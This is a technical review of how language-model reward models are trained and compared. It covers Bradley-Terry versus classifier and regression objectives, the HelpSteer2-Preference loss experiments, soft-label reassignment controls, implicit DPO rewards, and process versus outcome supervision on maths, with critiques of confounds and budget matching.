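Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed fitting the full ranking and splitting it into pairs. They assumed that the score is a linear function of $d$ known features and that labellers follow the Plackett-Luce model. They proved that both methods converge to the true scores, with an error that shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of rankings, not pairs. The full-ranking estimator has the lower variance when $n$ is large. In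 simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, it also had the smaller error, and the gap was larger for K = 9 than for K = 4, consistent with the table.

Zhu and colleagues' finite-sample guarantees instead favor split pairs, because only the error bound for the full ranking grows with K. They attribute this growth to a loose proof. Comparing upper bounds on each arm's error is therefore a poor way to predict which arm will do better on a real dataset.

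### Whether the loss needs to be Bradley-Terry

Bradley-Terry training estimates how probable each preference is. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that this is more than a reward model needs. Best-of-N sampling picks the same response if the scores are doubled or otherwise transformed without changing their order, so the loss only has to get that order right.

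Their alternative is an ordinary classifier trained on individual responses, ignoring the pairing. Each preferred response is labelled "won" and each rejected one "lost", and the classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and response. Its predicted log-odds of "won" serve as the score. If it classifies both members of a pair correctly, it also orders them correctly, so reducing classification errors limits ordering errors. Developers can also use methods that are awkward to train on pairs, such as decision trees.

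Ranking responses correctly is enough for best-of-N but not always for reinforcement learning, which maximises an average score. Suppose one policy's responses always score 1, and another's score 0 or 3 with equal probability. The second policy has the higher average, 1.5. Taking the square root of every score keeps all the responses in the same order but lowers the second policy's average to 0.87, while the first's stays at 1. A penalty for drifting from the starting model causes a similar problem, because the size of the reward determines how much drift is worthwhile.

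The guarantee behind the argument also holds only if the reward model matches more than 85% of the noisy labels. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers who supplied the training data 72% of the time. The guarantee does not apply to data like theirs, so the case for classifiers there rests on experiments.

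Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments. They used six language models to generate responses to prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, and gold reward models to label pairs of responses. The reward models they tested were small neural networks or decision trees trained on embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent each prompt and response. Each tested model picked the response it rated best out of 500, and its score was the gold reward of that response.

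Classifiers beat Bradley-Terry models with 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 labelled pairs. When the number of pairs was fixed at 40,000 and the share of wrong labels varied from 5% to 38%, Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as that share increased.

The classifiers' lead is odd because the simulated labellers followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. They chose the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\,|\Delta|)$, where $\beta$ is their skill. In large samples, no estimator should beat one that fits the true model of the labels. The lead therefore probably comes from finite samples, how the networks were trained, or information that the embeddings lack. Any of these could change with a larger reward model, and learning curves can cross as the sample grows.

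### Comparisons across prompts

Neither a classifier nor the Bradley-Terry loss requires both responses in a pair to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues prove that comparing responses to different prompts yields more correct labels on average. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, so they are hard to tell apart. In one of their examples, labellers get only 67% of same-prompt pairs right. Answers to different prompts differ more because the average quality also varies from prompt to prompt. The proof assumes that scores within each prompt have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution.

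However, an even match gives the least accurate label but the most information about $\Delta$, so another result in the same paper recommends comparing responses with similar rewards. The conflict disappears when the goal is to estimate a shared scoring rule rather than the gap in a single pair. Suppose the score is $\theta$ times one feature, and the two responses differ by $x$ on that feature. The label's information about $\theta$ is then $p(1-p)x^2$. This is zero for identical responses, and with $\theta = 1$ it peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. At larger gaps the outcome becomes too predictable, so the best pairs are a moderate distance apart.

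The experiments fit this account. Sun and colleagues took ten responses per prompt and built some pairs from the two middle-ranked responses and others from the best and the worst. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to improve the policy's output, and switching to cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. The switch made little difference for best-and-worst pairs. Randomly chosen pairs, the usual practice, had score gaps close to those of the middle pairs.

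The gold model applied the same accuracy curve to both kinds of pair, so the experiments assumed that cross-prompt comparisons are inherently no harder than same-prompt ones. But a person may not have a stable opinion on whether a good poem is better than a decent answer about tax.

### Where the theorems stop

All of these theorems assume that the model has the right form, and most assume that its inputs are fixed. Shah and colleagues give every item its own score, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has labelled. Zhu and colleagues freeze the features and fit only the last layer, though they acknowledge that InstructGPT's training also changes the features. Assuming a known noise level is also a simplification, since real labellers differ in skill and some prompts are harder than others.

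Sun and colleagues cover neural networks trained on fixed embeddings, provided that training comes close to the best possible fit. The main term of their error bound shrinks very slowly as labels are added when the embedding has many dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and typical smoothness values, doubling the number of labels reduces it by about 0.3%. The theorem shows that the method works with enough labels but does not establish how many are needed.

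Some preferences cannot be represented by giving each response a score. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise but does not correct it. Nine responses have 36 separate preference probabilities, which the Bradley-Terry model describes with eight free parameters.

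Rankings add the further assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. The standard counterexample is a commuter who is indifferent between a car and a red bus. Adding an identical blue bus should leave the car's share at one half, but the Plackett-Luce model predicts that it falls to a third. Near-duplicate responses from the same policy could distort a ranking in the same way.

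A better estimate of the scores does not always produce a better policy, even when every assumption about the labels holds. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which picking the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons the estimate uses. This happens because responses that the data rarely cover can, by chance, get estimated scores that are far too high. When they subtract an allowance for uncertainty from the scores before picking, the loss shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, even though the labels and estimated scores are the same.

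## Experiments that train different objectives on the same responses

Theoretical comparisons of ratings and preferences have to assume how noisy each kind of label is. An experiment can avoid that assumption by using a dataset that has both kinds of label for the same responses. Nvidia released such a dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, in October 2024. Wang and colleagues used it for what they call the first head-to-head comparison of Bradley-Terry and regression reward models on matched data.

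Their three conditions for a match are identical prompts and responses, labels that annotators produced for each training objective, and good label quality. Very noisy labels would limit both models' performance and hide any difference between them. Older human-labelled datasets don't meet the quality condition. Llama 3 70B scored under 60% on Chat-Hard after training on any of three such datasets, but over 80% after training on the HelpSteer2 ratings.

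### How annotators labelled the responses

In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia collected ratings of responses to prompts, over 95% of which came from ShareGPT, a site where people shared their ChatGPT conversations. Two different sources, mostly Nvidia's own language models, answered each prompt. At least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Nvidia kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped the prompts where even those differed by more than two points. That left 21,362 rated responses to 10,681 prompts, 95% of them for training.

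After rating both responses, the annotators compared them. They could call either one slightly better, better or much better, or declare neither valid, but they could not call a tie. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar answers for each pair and rounded the result to a whole number between −3 and 3. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three answers were too far apart, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero. Of the 7,118 pairs that remained, 6,766 were for training.

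The comparisons contain some information the ratings lack. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time.

### Three ways to use preference strength

The regular Bradley-Terry loss uses only the direction of a preference. An annotator who picks one of six options can convey up to 2.6 bits of information, and this loss uses at most one bit. A regression model learns from the full rating of each response. Nvidia paid for the whole judgement in both cases, so the budgets are equal when measured by number of judgements, even though the regular Bradley-Terry model has less information to learn from.

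Wang and colleagues tested two losses that keep the strength $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". With $\Delta$ as the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the three losses are

$$L_{\text{regular}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta) \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin loss comes from Meta's work on Llama 2. It subtracts the strength from the score gap, so a gap of 3 on a "much better" pair has the same loss as a gap of zero under the regular loss. This assumes that one step on the annotators' scale equals one unit of score. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, which multiplies the regular loss by the strength, as if each "much better" pair appeared three times in the dataset. It doesn't assume that steps on the scale match units of score. The table shows the three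 losses for a "much better" pair.

| Score gap $\Delta$ | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss stays large even when the model ranks the pair correctly with a gap of 1. The scaled loss falls quickly once the order is right, and it penalises the worst mistakes most. The slope of each loss determines how strongly a pair changes the model. The slope is never steeper than 1 under the margin loss but can reach 3 under the scaled loss. Wang and colleagues expect the scaled loss to be less sensitive to annotation errors, because people make more errors on slight preferences, which this loss weights least.

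### Results on Llama 3.1 70B

All the reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The scores are from RewardBench:

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five qualities | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
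| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

Wang and colleagues compare the best model of each type, which score 93.0 and 92.7, and conclude that the label format and training approach matter little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. If they had tested regression against only the regular loss, it would have appeared to win by 1.5 points. The gap between the two regression variants is also twice the gap between the best models of each type.

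The smaller label budget doesn't fully explain the regular loss's lower score, because the margin loss uses the same preference strengths as the scaled loss and scores no higher overall than the regular loss. Perhaps the margin loss uses the strengths poorly, or perhaps the scaled loss gains from putting more weight on clear-cut pairs rather than from the strengths themselves.

The ranking also differs by category. The regular Bradley-Terry model scores 2.1 points higher than the helpfulness regression model on Reasoning, but about 4 points lower on both Chat-Hard and Safety. Nvidia excluded prompts containing code because its annotators lacked the expertise, and the dataset contains no unsafe content. Safety and the coding half of Reasoning therefore test how well each model generalises beyond its training data. A benchmark made up mostly of maths and code would have favoured the regular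 Bradley-Terry loss.

### How closely the arms matched

The regression models trained on about 20,300 responses, but the Bradley-Terry models trained on only 13,532 because the preference data excluded disputed and near-tied pairs. A regression model can learn from two responses that both have a rating of 3, while these Bradley-Terry losses have no label for a tie.

The regression models also made two passes over their data, while the Bradley-Terry models made one because a second pass led to overfitting. In total, a regression model processed three times as many responses as a Bradley-Terry model and used three times the compute (24 node-hours compared with 8). It is reasonable to give each objective the schedule that suits it, but the regression models had more responses, more judgements and more compute. Training a regression model on only the 13,532 shared responses would show how much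 these advantages contribute.

Dropping pairs may also have helped the Bradley-Terry arm by removing noise. In a later test with the scaled loss, Wang and colleagues put the disputed pairs back, and the score fell by 1.0 point. It fell by another 0.4 when they averaged all the annotations instead of the three most similar. Cleaning the labels had about as large an effect as switching from the regular loss to regression.

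The order of the annotators' tasks is harder to correct for. Someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second, and the preferences have a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The ratings may also contain comparative information, since Nvidia had annotators rate the two responses one after the other so that the scores would reflect the gap between them. Both effects make the two kinds of label more alike, which would tend to make the arms score alike. Using separate groups of annotators for ratings and preferences, like the randomly assigned workers in Shah and colleagues' tests, would have avoided this.

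The annotation instructions also differed. For the comparisons, annotators had to put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and choose the shorter response if the two were otherwise equal. The better regression model was trained only on helpfulness ratings. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from what the annotators had to judge, rather than from whether they gave ratings or comparisons.

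### How Wang and colleagues chose the reported scores

Each arm had the same tuning budget. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates per loss and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps. They then ran RewardBench on the three checkpoints with the lowest validation loss and on the last checkpoint, and reported the highest of the four scores. Because they used the benchmark both to select models and to evaluate them, every score in the table is probably a little too high. This bias is larger for an arm whose scores vary more between checkpoints, so it may not cancel out when the arms are compared.

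The search may also have underestimated the regular Bradley-Terry loss. Its best learning rate was the highest of the three tried, so a higher one might have worked better. The regression model with five qualities, by contrast, had an advantage. Its final score is a weighted sum of five predictions, and Wang and colleagues chose the weights by a grid search on RewardBench itself, trying 21 values per weight, or about four million combinations. It still scored lower than the model that predicts only helpfulness.

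One of their checks gives a rough idea of how much scores can move by chance. They removed 42 training prompts that shared a seven-word sequence with RewardBench and retrained their combined model. Its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, although most of the matches came from stock phrases. This 0.4-point drop is larger than the 0.3-point gap between regression and scaled Bradley-Terry, so that gap is too small to interpret without repeated runs. The comparison also uses only one base model, whereas Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models on 40 base models.

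### The combined model and converted ratings

Nvidia trained its leaderboard entry on both kinds of label. The model started from the weights of the helpfulness regression model and scored 93.7 after training with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. It had more labels and more compute than either single-stage model, so its score doesn't show which objective is better, though it does suggest that the two kinds of label complement each other.

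Three further runs help to explain the gain:

- Continuing from the regression model with the regular loss gave 92.7, and with the margin loss 93.0. Neither improved on the regression model's own 93.0.
- Reversing the order, with scaled Bradley-Terry first and regression second, gave only 92.2. The Bradley-Terry scores ran from about −35 to 5, so the regression stage began with enormous errors on a scale of 0 to 4.
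- Replacing the collected preferences with preferences computed from the ratings gave 92.9. The extra training stage alone therefore doesn't account for the gain.

The last run is weaker evidence against converting ratings into preferences in general. In conversion, the response with the higher helpfulness rating becomes the chosen one, and the difference between the ratings can serve as the preference strength. The regression model had already learned from these ratings, so the converted pairs gave it almost no new information, though they might still work well for training a model from scratch. A better test would train one scaled Bradley-Terry model from scratch on converted pairs and another on collected preferences. Wang and colleagues say only that converted ratings gave "comparatively lackluster" results in early experiments.

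Their experiments with DPO, which trains a policy directly on the pairs, come closer to that test because both policies started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a policy's answers with a baseline's, the policy trained on collected preferences won 40.4% of the time and the one trained on converted ratings won 32.6%, compared with 38.1% for the starting model. This supports the requirement that annotators produce each label for its purpose. However, Nvidia also filtered the two sets of pairs differently, and for about 27% of the prompts the responses had equal helpfulness ratings, which gave no clear preference to convert.

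The final step from 93.7 to the leaderboard score of 94.1 involved no new labels. Wang and colleagues used ExPO, which extends the change in weights from the regression model to the combined model further in the same direction. They first tried ten extrapolation factors between 1.1 and 2.0, and 1.6 worked best. Then they tried every hundredth from 1.51 to 1.69 and chose 1.52. They do not state which score they used to compare the factors. A smooth curve with its peak at 1.52 would normally be higher at 1.5 than at 1.6, but 1.6 scored higher in the first round. The choice of 1.52 in the second round was therefore probably due to noise, and some of the 0.4-point gain may be noise too.

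### Sixty reward models and a reassignment control

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, by contrast, gave every arm the same training settings. They trained 60 reward models, one for each combination of five objectives, four sets of targets and three random seeds. All 60 used DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model, and learned from the same 99,926 pairs in one pass with one learning rate. The researchers always evaluated the final model, so they could not select a checkpoint that happened to score well.

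The targets are soft labels. Instead of treating the chosen response as certainly better, a soft label gives a probability $t$ that it is better, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -t\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when $\Delta = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$, which gives a score gap of 2.9 for a target of 0.95 and 4.6 for a target of 0.99. With an ordinary hard label ($t = 1$), the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

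The other four objectives modify the Bradley-Terry loss. NormBT weights each pair according to how differently the model represents the two responses. BSR penalises batches whose average score is far from zero. APLOT subtracts a margin that adapts to the pair, and DARM adds a second task of distinguishing the real prompt from versions with missing words.

With soft labels, a model could benefit either from the mix of values or from having the right value on the right pair. Lin and colleagues separated the two with a reassignment control, comparing four sets of targets. "Intact" targets stay with their own pairs. "Reassigned" targets are the same values shuffled among pairs from the same data source, so three pairs with targets of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 might end up with 0.95, 0.99 and 0.91. Shuffling leaves the mean and spread unchanged. "Uniform" targets give every pair the average for its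 source, and the last set uses hard labels.

The table shows accuracy with hard labels, then the average size of the score gap with each kind of soft target, as a fraction of the gap with hard labels.

| Objective | Accuracy, hard labels | Gap, uniform | Gap, intact | Gap, reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| NormBT | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| BSR | 74.6% | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
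| APLOT | 73.7% | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| DARM | 73.6% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Soft targets barely changed accuracy. Every objective stayed within 0.23 points of its own hard-label version, and the confidence intervals all lay within one point. The score gaps did change, and were larger with intact targets than with reassigned ones for all five objectives and all three seeds. The result held for the Bradley-Terry loss when Lin and colleagues repeated the shuffle in three different ways. Both sets of targets had the same values, so only their placement can explain the difference.

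The researchers also measured how much scores changed when they edited a response, for example by cutting it to about 55% of its length or adding a sentence of agreement. Uniform targets made scores less sensitive to such edits than intact targets did with the Bradley-Terry loss and APLOT, but more sensitive with NormBT. The direction of these differences was the same for all three seeds, but it varied between seeds for BSR and DARM. Someone who tested soft labels with only one objective could therefore reach a conclusion that doesn't hold for another.

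Part of this effect is only a change of scale. Halving every score halves the gaps between scores and the amount they change after an edit, but the ranking of responses stays the same. Lin and colleagues checked this for the Bradley-Terry loss and APLOT by shrinking the scores of the hard-label models to match the soft-label ones. For the Bradley-Terry loss, no clear difference in sensitivity remained. For APLOT, the uniform targets reduced sensitivity more than shrinking did.

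The small change in accuracy is also less surprising given how the soft targets were made. Each is 90% hard label and 10% a model's estimate, so all of them lie between 0.905 and 0.995. The estimates came from a simple classifier, not human annotators. The classifier used DeBERTa-v3-base's own representations of the responses, and pairs with high targets were already easy for the reward models. With hard labels, the Bradley-Terry models got 90% of the pairs in the upper half of the estimates right and 57% in the lower half. Reassignment therefore moved high targets, which require large reward gaps, onto hard pairs. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may not hold for labels from an independent source.

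Comparisons between objectives are less reliable than comparisons between targets. NormBT and DARM differ by about one point in accuracy, and that gap could reflect the learning rate, which was not tuned for either. DARM training also split its batches into smaller pieces than the others. The targets are compared within one objective under identical settings, so poor tuning is less likely to favour one of them. Every comparison used the same base model and cut longer answers to fit a limit of 512 tokens for the prompt and response together.

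A reassignment control would also help interpret HelpSteer2-Preference. Shuffling the strengths 1, 2 and 3 among the pairs would keep the scaled loss and its mix of weights but remove the information about which preferences were strong. If the shuffled version also scored 92.7, the gain over the regular loss could not come from the annotators' judgements of strength.

### Changing only how a model computes the reward

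A comparison can also hold the training objective fixed and vary how the model computes its score. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of reward models from the same language model, on the same preferences and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit model in each pair is an ordinary scalar reward model, with an extra layer that computes the score from the language model's internal representation of the whole response. The implicit model has no extra layer and computes its score from the probability of the response.

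The implicit reward comes from DPO. Under the usual reinforcement-learning penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best possible policy gives each response the probability

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

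The term $\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. DPO puts the rest of the expression into that loss and trains the policy directly. Any policy trained this way can also score responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is about 150 times more probable under the trained policy than under the reference policy has an implicit reward of 0.5.

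Razin and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in both ways, using three random seeds. They trained on either UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat preferences, or RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect maths solutions. They then measured accuracy on new examples from the training dataset, on similar content in different wording, and on a different domain. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1 produced the new wording by paraphrasing the responses or translating them into French and Spanish.

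| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other maths problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The differences are far larger than those between the losses in HelpSteer2-Preference, even though the data and the loss are the same. A DPO model and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can therefore differ by ten points on a leaderboard for reasons unrelated to labels or loss.

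The explanation that Razin and colleagues propose is that implicit models depend more on the exact words. They analyse one training step on a pair while keeping the internal representations fixed. For an explicit model, the score of some other response changes by

$$\eta\,g\,\big\langle h,\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\big\rangle$$

where $h$ is the representation of that response, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that shrinks as the model gets the pair right. The score rises if the response resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one, whatever words it uses. For an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. The probabilities of all possible next tokens have to sum to one, so making "Certainly" more probable at the start of an answer makes "Sure" less probable. A paraphrase of a good response can lose reward as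 a result.

The effect was extreme in a small experiment where researchers trained both types of model to prefer statements of agreement over statements of disagreement, using only four wordings of each. Both types were perfect on those wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models preferred the correct response only about 2% of the time.

They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The models had to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models recognised them with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models, but could not produce a single correct one. Models evidently don't need to learn to generate correct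 answers to recognise them.

The word-level account does not explain why implicit models did ten points better on maths and code after training on chat, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open. The gap matters for benchmarks because maths and code make up a quarter of the overall RewardBench score. The implicit model looks clearly better in a comparison that tests only those subjects and clearly worse in one that tests only chat.

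## Step labels against outcome labels and the cost of annotation

Process and outcome reward models can learn from the same maths solutions, but step labels cost more than outcome labels. A program can label an outcome by comparing the final answer with a known one, whereas someone has to read the reasoning to label the steps. The two best-known comparisons, from DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023, disagree about whether step labels produce a better reward model. In each study's main experiment, the process and outcome models had very different training data, so differences in budget may partly explain the disagreement.

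### DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues used GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained a 70-billion-parameter policy to imitate worked solutions, then used it to generate new solutions to train the reward models.

For the outcome model, the policy generated 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems, about 683,000 in total, and a program checked the answers. For the process model, human annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and every later step counted as incorrect. After the researchers removed unreliable annotations, 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels remained. The outcome model had 438 times as many solutions and 69 times as many labels.

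The solutions also differed in difficulty. To make the most of the annotators' time, Uesato and colleagues gave them only problems on which the policy's most common answer was wrong. Because the annotated dataset was small, they also started the process model from the outcome model's weights, so it benefited from both outcome and step labels. The experiment therefore measures what 9,856 step labels add to an outcome model, not whether step labels can replace outcome labels.

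Step labels added little in Uesato and colleagues' comparison. Each reward model weighted the votes of 96 new solutions to each of 1,319 test problems. The final answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the outcome model and 14.1% with the process model, a difference of about nine problems. An unweighted vote was wrong on 22.3%. Among solutions with the right answer, 4.4% contained a faulty step with the outcome model and 3.5% with the process model, but each rate comes from 200 problems, so the difference is about two solutions.

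The results were similar partly because the outcome model had learned to judge steps anyway. Its step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to maths, where faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

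Two papers disagree about which kind of supervision needed less data in Uesato and colleagues' study. Uesato and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision needs less labelling, because they compare a final answer of one to four tokens with a worked solution of several hundred. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, say the study showed that process supervision got similar results with less data, which is true if data means the number of solutions the reward models learned from.

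### OpenAI's large-scale comparison

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on MATH, a harder dataset of competition problems, with reward models trained from GPT-4. Annotators labelled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and for nearly all the data they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Those problems include 4,500 from MATH's test set, which left 500 for testing.

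The researchers used active learning to choose which solutions to label, so that annotators spent their time on examples the current process model got wrong. In each of ten rounds, GPT-4 wrote many solutions per problem and the best process model so far scored them. Annotators then labelled the highest-scoring solutions among those with a wrong final answer, and the researchers retrained the process model on the new labels. As a result, only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the correct final answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

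The outcome model trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, none of them in PRM800K. If these covered the same 12,000 problems, it had 1.2 million solutions, 16 times as many as the process model. The process model made two passes over its data and the outcome model made one. Lightman and colleagues say that the training sets are not comparable, and that each model was their best attempt at a strong reward model of its kind.

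The process model chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time when picking the best of 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The outcome model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and it fell further behind the process model as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from recent exams and competitions, with 100 solutions each, the process model got 72.9% right, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

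Active selection is a confound because only the process arm trained on errors that a reward model had already scored highly, and a search over 1,860 solutions is likely to turn up such errors. The selection also relied on free outcome labels, since only solutions with wrong answers qualified.

Training both arms on the selected solutions would also have been unfair. When 86% of solutions are wrong, the outcome label is mostly predictable, while the position of the first mistake still varies. Lightman and colleagues thought that training an outcome model on PRM800K's solutions alone would be a problem. They tried mixing in random solutions, but the resulting model was no better than their outcome model.

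### The small-scale repair

To separate the effect of the labels from that of the selection, Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4. A small policy generated between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. The large process model from the first experiment labelled them in place of human annotators, much like the gold reward model of Gao and colleagues. A step counted as wrong if the large model gave the negative label a probability above 20%.

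Each set of solutions served to train three kinds of reward model, which differed only in their labels:

- The process models learned from the large model's step labels, up to and including the first mistake.
- One group of outcome models learned from the large model's overall verdict, which was "correct" only if it accepted every step.
- The other outcome models learned from an automatic check of the final answer.

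Labeling steps only up to the first mistake limits the advantage of the process arm. For a correct solution, the step labels add nothing to the outcome label, since both indicate that every step is right. For an incorrect solution, they add only the location of the first mistake.

At every dataset size, the process models were better than both kinds of outcome model at choosing the best of 500 solutions. The researchers trained each model with three random seeds. Outcome models trained on the large model's judgments did noticeably better than those trained on answer checks, which accept solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The large model rejects many of these solutions.

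Lightman and colleagues also trained process models on actively selected solutions. To select them, a small process model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers made up 80% of the training set, and the highest-scoring of the remaining solutions made up the other 20%. From the slopes of the fitted trend lines, Lightman and colleagues estimate that this selection made the labels 2.6 times as efficient as labels on random solutions. The model trained on the largest selected dataset fell slightly below the trend line, possibly because that dataset used a fifth of the pool.

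If the factor of 2.6 also held at large scale, the 75,000 selected solutions would be equivalent to about 195,000 random ones. The outcome arm had roughly six times that number, so active selection alone is unlikely to explain why it performed worse. But this estimate is rough, because the large-scale selection followed a different procedure and retrained the selecting model in every round.

Lightman and colleagues also use the small-scale results to explain DeepMind's finding. In their data, process models trained on a few solutions did about as well as outcome models trained on many, but did better when both were trained on the same number. This explanation fits the label counts in the two studies, but the OpenAI study also used harder problems and a stronger base model.

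### What the repair leaves open

The labeller in the small-scale experiment is itself a process reward model, so its step labels may be easier for a smaller model of the same kind to copy than labels from a group of people with different habits. The final test reduces this concern because it uses MATH's reference answers instead of the labeller's labels.

Labelling errors may also hurt the outcome arm more than the process arm. If the labeller wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, it will reject 18% of sound ten-step solutions, and each of those gives the outcome arm a wrong label. The process arm loses less because the labels before the rejected step are still right. The labeller's errors could therefore explain part of the gap between the models that share it, but not why the models trained on answer checks did worse still.

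Lightman and colleagues point out that when nobody can check a final answer automatically, labelling the outcome takes about as much work as labelling the steps, because an annotator has to find the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct. This argument doesn't apply to the result on MATH, where a program checks the answers. Outcome labels there cost almost nothing, so the two arms had very different annotation costs even though their solutions were identical.

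### Three equal budgets for the same experiment

PRM800K has about 10.7 step labels per solution. The number of solutions a matched outcome arm should get depends on what the experimenter counts. To calculate the cost in money, suppose that annotators charge $1 to label the steps of a solution and that a policy generates text at $1 per million tokens. A solution has about 625 tokens, the average that *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports for the maths solutions in its dataset.

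| Quantity matched to 75,000 solutions with step labels | Solutions in the outcome arm | Solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 75,000 | 6 |
| Judgements | 800,000 | 67 |
| Money, if people grade the solutions | About 75,000 | 6 |
| Money, if a program checks the answers | 120 million | 10,000 |

OpenAI's outcome arm did not match the process arm in solutions, labels or cost. It had 1.2 million solutions, 16 times as many as the process arm, and 1.5 times as many labels, but at the assumed prices it cost $750, compared with $75,000 for the process arm. The outcome arm lost despite having more labels, but one could argue that the comparison was unfair because so much less was spent on it.

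The second complaint is weaker than it looks from the calculation, because nobody would spend the money on 10,000 solutions to each problem. Solutions to the same problem repeat the same mistakes, so each new one adds less. Researchers using outcome labels would sensibly buy new problems with known answers instead, and they would have to include the cost of finding these problems in the budget.

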